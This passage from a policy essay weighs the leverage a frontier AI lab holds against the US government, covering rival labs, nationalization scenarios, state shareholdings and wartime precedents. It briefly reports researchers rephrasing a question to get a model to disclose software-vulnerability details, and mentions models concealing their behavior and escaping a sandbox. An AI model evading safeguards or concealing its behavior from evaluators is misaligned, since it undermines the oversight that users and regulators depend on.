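| Several labs make similar models | Lowers R | Weaker |
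| Little revenue comes from the state | Lowers L | Stronger, unless the state can scare off other customers |
| Much of the asset is knowledge held by staff | Raises C | Stronger, but only over future models |
| The lab keeps making new versions | Raises both C and A | Mixed |
| Officials can't easily check the danger | Raises A in their eyes | Weaker |
| There is no declared war | Raises C, but R can fall over time | Mixed |

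### Rival labs and other customers

No lab dominates AI as du Pont dominated gunpowder in 1917. Amodei wrote that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The Pentagon now avoids depending on a single lab. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in June, after moving about two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

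A lab can insist on a delay about as long as its lead over its nearest rival plus the time the state needs to change suppliers. Suppose a lab could deliver a model today but insists on six more weeks of security work. If its nearest rival needs twelve weeks to match the model, the state waits, because switching would take at least twelve weeks. If the rival needs only two weeks, the state switches unless moving its work to the new model would take more than four weeks. The Pentagon's first change of supplier took about seven months, but the next should be quicker because the Pentagon has already installed several labs' models.

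Labs get a much smaller share of their revenue from the state than a typical arms maker does. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The Pentagon agreement it lost was worth about $25 million a quarter, or roughly 0.15 percent of that revenue. Napalm made up a larger share of Dow's sales. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, so it could survive a long dispute.

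But the state can still threaten a lab's other revenue. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. A manufacturer in the 1940s was similarly exposed if the government withdrew its priorities for scarce materials. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. It also warned that its views on safety might bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, six times its cash. It therefore needs the confidence of investors and customers much more than it needs the Pentagon's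 money.

### What the state would get by taking over a lab

A lab owns or rents large data centers, which the state could seize much as it seized shell factories. The ability to make the next model would be harder to seize. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by someone who spent a few years on the technical side of a lab, argues that nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model, and that success depends on a small number of researchers, how well they work together, and partly luck. Meta hired leading researchers away from its competitors with enormous pay packages and still didn't catch up.

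The essay follows an invented dispute in which the government gradually takes control of Anthropic:

1. The government gets an existing model on its own terms, but within three months the model is no longer among the best.
2. It gets a newer model, which refuses some military requests because of how the lab trained it.
3. It compels the lab to retrain the model, and the work takes twice as long as usual.
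4. Three or four senior researchers leave, and their teams have to reorganize.
5. Investors worry about further interference, so the lab struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered.
6. The government guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats and more classified work, which slow the lab further.

In this thought experiment by an insider, the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind its competitors. People who work in labs have reason to think they are hard to replace. The historical cases are mixed. Air Associates fell behind on production under its government-approved managers, and Whittle's engineers left when the British state absorbed Power Jets. But the Junkers company kept growing after the Nazis removed its founder.

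The argument is strongest for future models. A state that wants only the current model needs a copy of the weights and a few people who can run it, so C is much lower. The staff's leverage may also shrink. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. A state that had seized a lab could use the lab's models for the same work.

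Du Pont's responsibility for plutonium ended when it handed over the metal, but a customer that wants the best AI model has to return to a lab every few months. Each time, the lab gets another chance to insist on its conditions, and the state has a reason not to ruin the relationship. But the customer also has to trust the lab not to change the next version in unwelcome ways. In September, the D.C. Circuit treated this need for trust as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic. Officials who share that concern will be more reluctant to accept a lab's conditions, even if the current model does everything they ask.

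### Danger that officials can't measure

In 1917, the US government could bargain with the copper producers because the Federal Trade Commission had worked out what copper cost to make. Officials today have no equally definite measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

The Commerce Department's June order is an example. According to media reports that Roytburg summarizes, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. They took this finding to the White House, and the order followed. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained that there was "nothing open and public"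 about how the government was judging the danger.

Here the government claimed that a model was dangerous and the lab disagreed. When a lab makes that claim, officials have a similar problem, because they can't easily tell whether a lab that wants another six weeks is being careful or stalling. People disagreed in the same way over whether the aircraft makers of 1940 were prudent or on strike. The labs have trouble measuring the danger too. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their behavior.

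This uncertainty weakens a lab's position because officials can easily see the disadvantages of waiting but not the benefits. A visible incident, such as a model escaping its sandbox, makes a delay easier to defend. Outside evaluators might have the same effect without an incident, if officials trusted them more than they trust the company.

### Rivalry without a declared war

The United States has not declared war since 1942. It fought in Iran in 2026, but most of the pressure to speed up AI comes from a long rivalry with China. This probably makes it harder for the government to compel a lab. The 1916 powers to order and seize apply only in war or when war is imminent, and voters who aren't making sacrifices themselves may have more sympathy for a company that resists. Truman lost the steel case even though American troops were fighting in Korea.

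The Defense Production Act does not require a war. Göring's steelworks at Salzgitter took three years to produce any steel, but a government that expects to compete with China for decades can spend several years training officers to use other models or paying a more cooperative lab to catch up.

### What forecasters expect

Some AI governance researchers expect soft nationalization, in which the state gradually gains control over privately owned labs through many partial measures. They doubt the government will take full ownership, because some labs belong to companies worth trillions of dollars and do much of their work for ordinary customers. Officials mainly want specific powers, such as the power to keep advanced models away from China, and can get these without owning a lab. Governments also tend to react to events one at a time.

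The events of 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. Between February and June, the US government excluded one lab, threatened to compel it, restricted who could use two of its models, and talked about acquiring shares in several labs. But the forecast is hard to prove wrong, because almost any new rule counts as a partial measure.

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start a project like the Manhattan Project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could be trusted to handle AI far more capable than people or to keep it from foreign spies. The government might form a partnership with the labs and cloud-computing companies rather than own everything, he thought, with national security officials in effect in charge. That would put the labs in much the same position as Du Pont at Hanford.

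The two forecasts differ mainly over how alarmed officials will become. The expense of a takeover is a good argument against it as long as officials see AI as one important technology among several, but the argument would be weaker if they thought AI would decide who dominates the world.

### Shares in the labs

On June 5, 2026, President Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. Senator Bernie Sanders had just made a similar proposal that the government own half of each large AI company.

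Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a much smaller share. He wanted the leading AI companies each to give 5 percent of their equity to an American sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for when it went public, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion. But in early July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed such an arrangement with the White House.

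*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the problem of conflicting interests. A government that owns part of a lab makes money when the lab grows, so it might hesitate to delay a profitable model on safety grounds. It could also use even a small stake to influence the lab's decisions. The Trump administration has obtained shares or special rights in about a dozen companies. It used its rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*.

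The government could also seize a lab's shares. Porcaro (*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, 2026) points out that the Constitution requires "just compensation" for seized property but does not otherwise limit what the government may seize. If a company has 100 million shares trading at $2, the government could take them all for $200 million. Porcaro expects the owners to sue for more, but argues that the government might still pay far less than $1.4 trillion for Anthropic. The shareholders of Short Brothers also asked for more and lost in Britain's highest court, though an American court might decide differently.

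### Would state control make AI worse or safer?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to all of these arrangements, including small shareholdings. It argues that AI has advanced quickly because many companies try different things and most fail, whereas a government that owned part of the industry would choose which companies and methods to support. Officials also tend to protect the companies they oversee. The institute cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the agency that set American airfares in the 1970s and concluded that the best remedy was to abolish it.

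The wartime record only partly supports this objection. The Reichswerke's main division lost money throughout the war, but Hanford, with the government in charge, went from a drawing to a working plutonium plant in about two years. However, Hanford had a single, well-defined product, and the government left most of the engineering to du Pont. The objection is more persuasive for AI, where nobody knows which research will work.

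People who favor more state control argue that it could make AI safer. Intelligence agencies know more about stopping foreign spies than a startup does. A single national project would not have to race against American competitors, so it could use its lead to test models properly. And a government can set rules for every lab, while a lab that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

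The last argument also supports regulation without a takeover, which is what Amodei wants. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. If Congress passed such rules, labs would no longer have to defend these conditions one at a time.

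Hanford suggests that state control makes a technology safer only if officials care enough about safety. The government isolated the reactors there but refused to wait for the pilot plant. Officials rushing a national AI project to beat China could easily make similar choices, and fewer outsiders would be able to object.

### How far to trust the historical record

Historians hear about public disputes more often than about quiet compliance or quiet agreement. This can distort the record in either direction. Suppose 100 suppliers each ask for a limit on how the state uses their product:

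| | State quietly accepts | Supplier quietly gives up | Public dispute, supplier wins | Public dispute, supplier loses | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 60 | 30 | 1 | 9 | 61 percent |
| Second case | 0 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 1 percent |

A historian who knew only about the ten disputes would estimate a success rate of 10 percent in both cases.

Most wartime disputes were about money or labor, so there are also very few over safety or end use to learn from. The labor cases show how officials used their powers and how long courts took, but a government that seized a retailer to enforce a union contract would not necessarily seize a lab over a surveillance clause.

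Total war also differs from a long rivalry. Between 1942 and 1945, most Americans accepted rationing and a military draft, and nearly everyone expected the emergency to end. The Cold War, when telegraph companies cooperated with the NSA and du Pont returned to weapons work, is a better comparison in this respect. But the government already knew roughly what it wanted from those companies. Anthropic's dispute is the only direct test for a frontier lab, and a different administration might have handled it differently.

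### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows like a ratchet. In a war or depression, people want the government to act, and it takes on new powers. When the crisis ends, it gives up only some of them, so it enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last. Officials and businesses that benefit from the new arrangements defend them, and courts that have approved a power once are likely to do so again. Higgs thought it especially important that people come to see as normal what they once accepted only in an emergency.

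In March 1933, for example, Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law against trading with the enemy. But Higgs did not think a crisis was enough by itself. In the depression of the 1890s, the federal government did fairly little because its leaders believed it should stay out of the economy.

A main criticism of Higgs's argument is that government might have grown without the crises. Voters in richer countries have tended to want pensions, schools and health care, whether or not their country had fought a war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still ended up with a larger government, relative to its economy, than the United States. Higgs can answer that he was more interested in the government's powers than in its spending. But powers are much harder to measure, so it is hard to tell how much of their growth a crisis caused.

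The mobilization laws offer some support to both Higgs and his critics. Congress let the seizure power of the 1943 act and the DPA's requisition power lapse, which seems to count against a ratchet. But it kept the 1916 powers for a future war and has renewed the DPA's power to place orders dozens of times. Both Higgs and his critics were writing mainly about emergencies that ended. If the rivalry with China lasts for decades, Congress may never have an obvious occasion to take back the powers it grants over AI.
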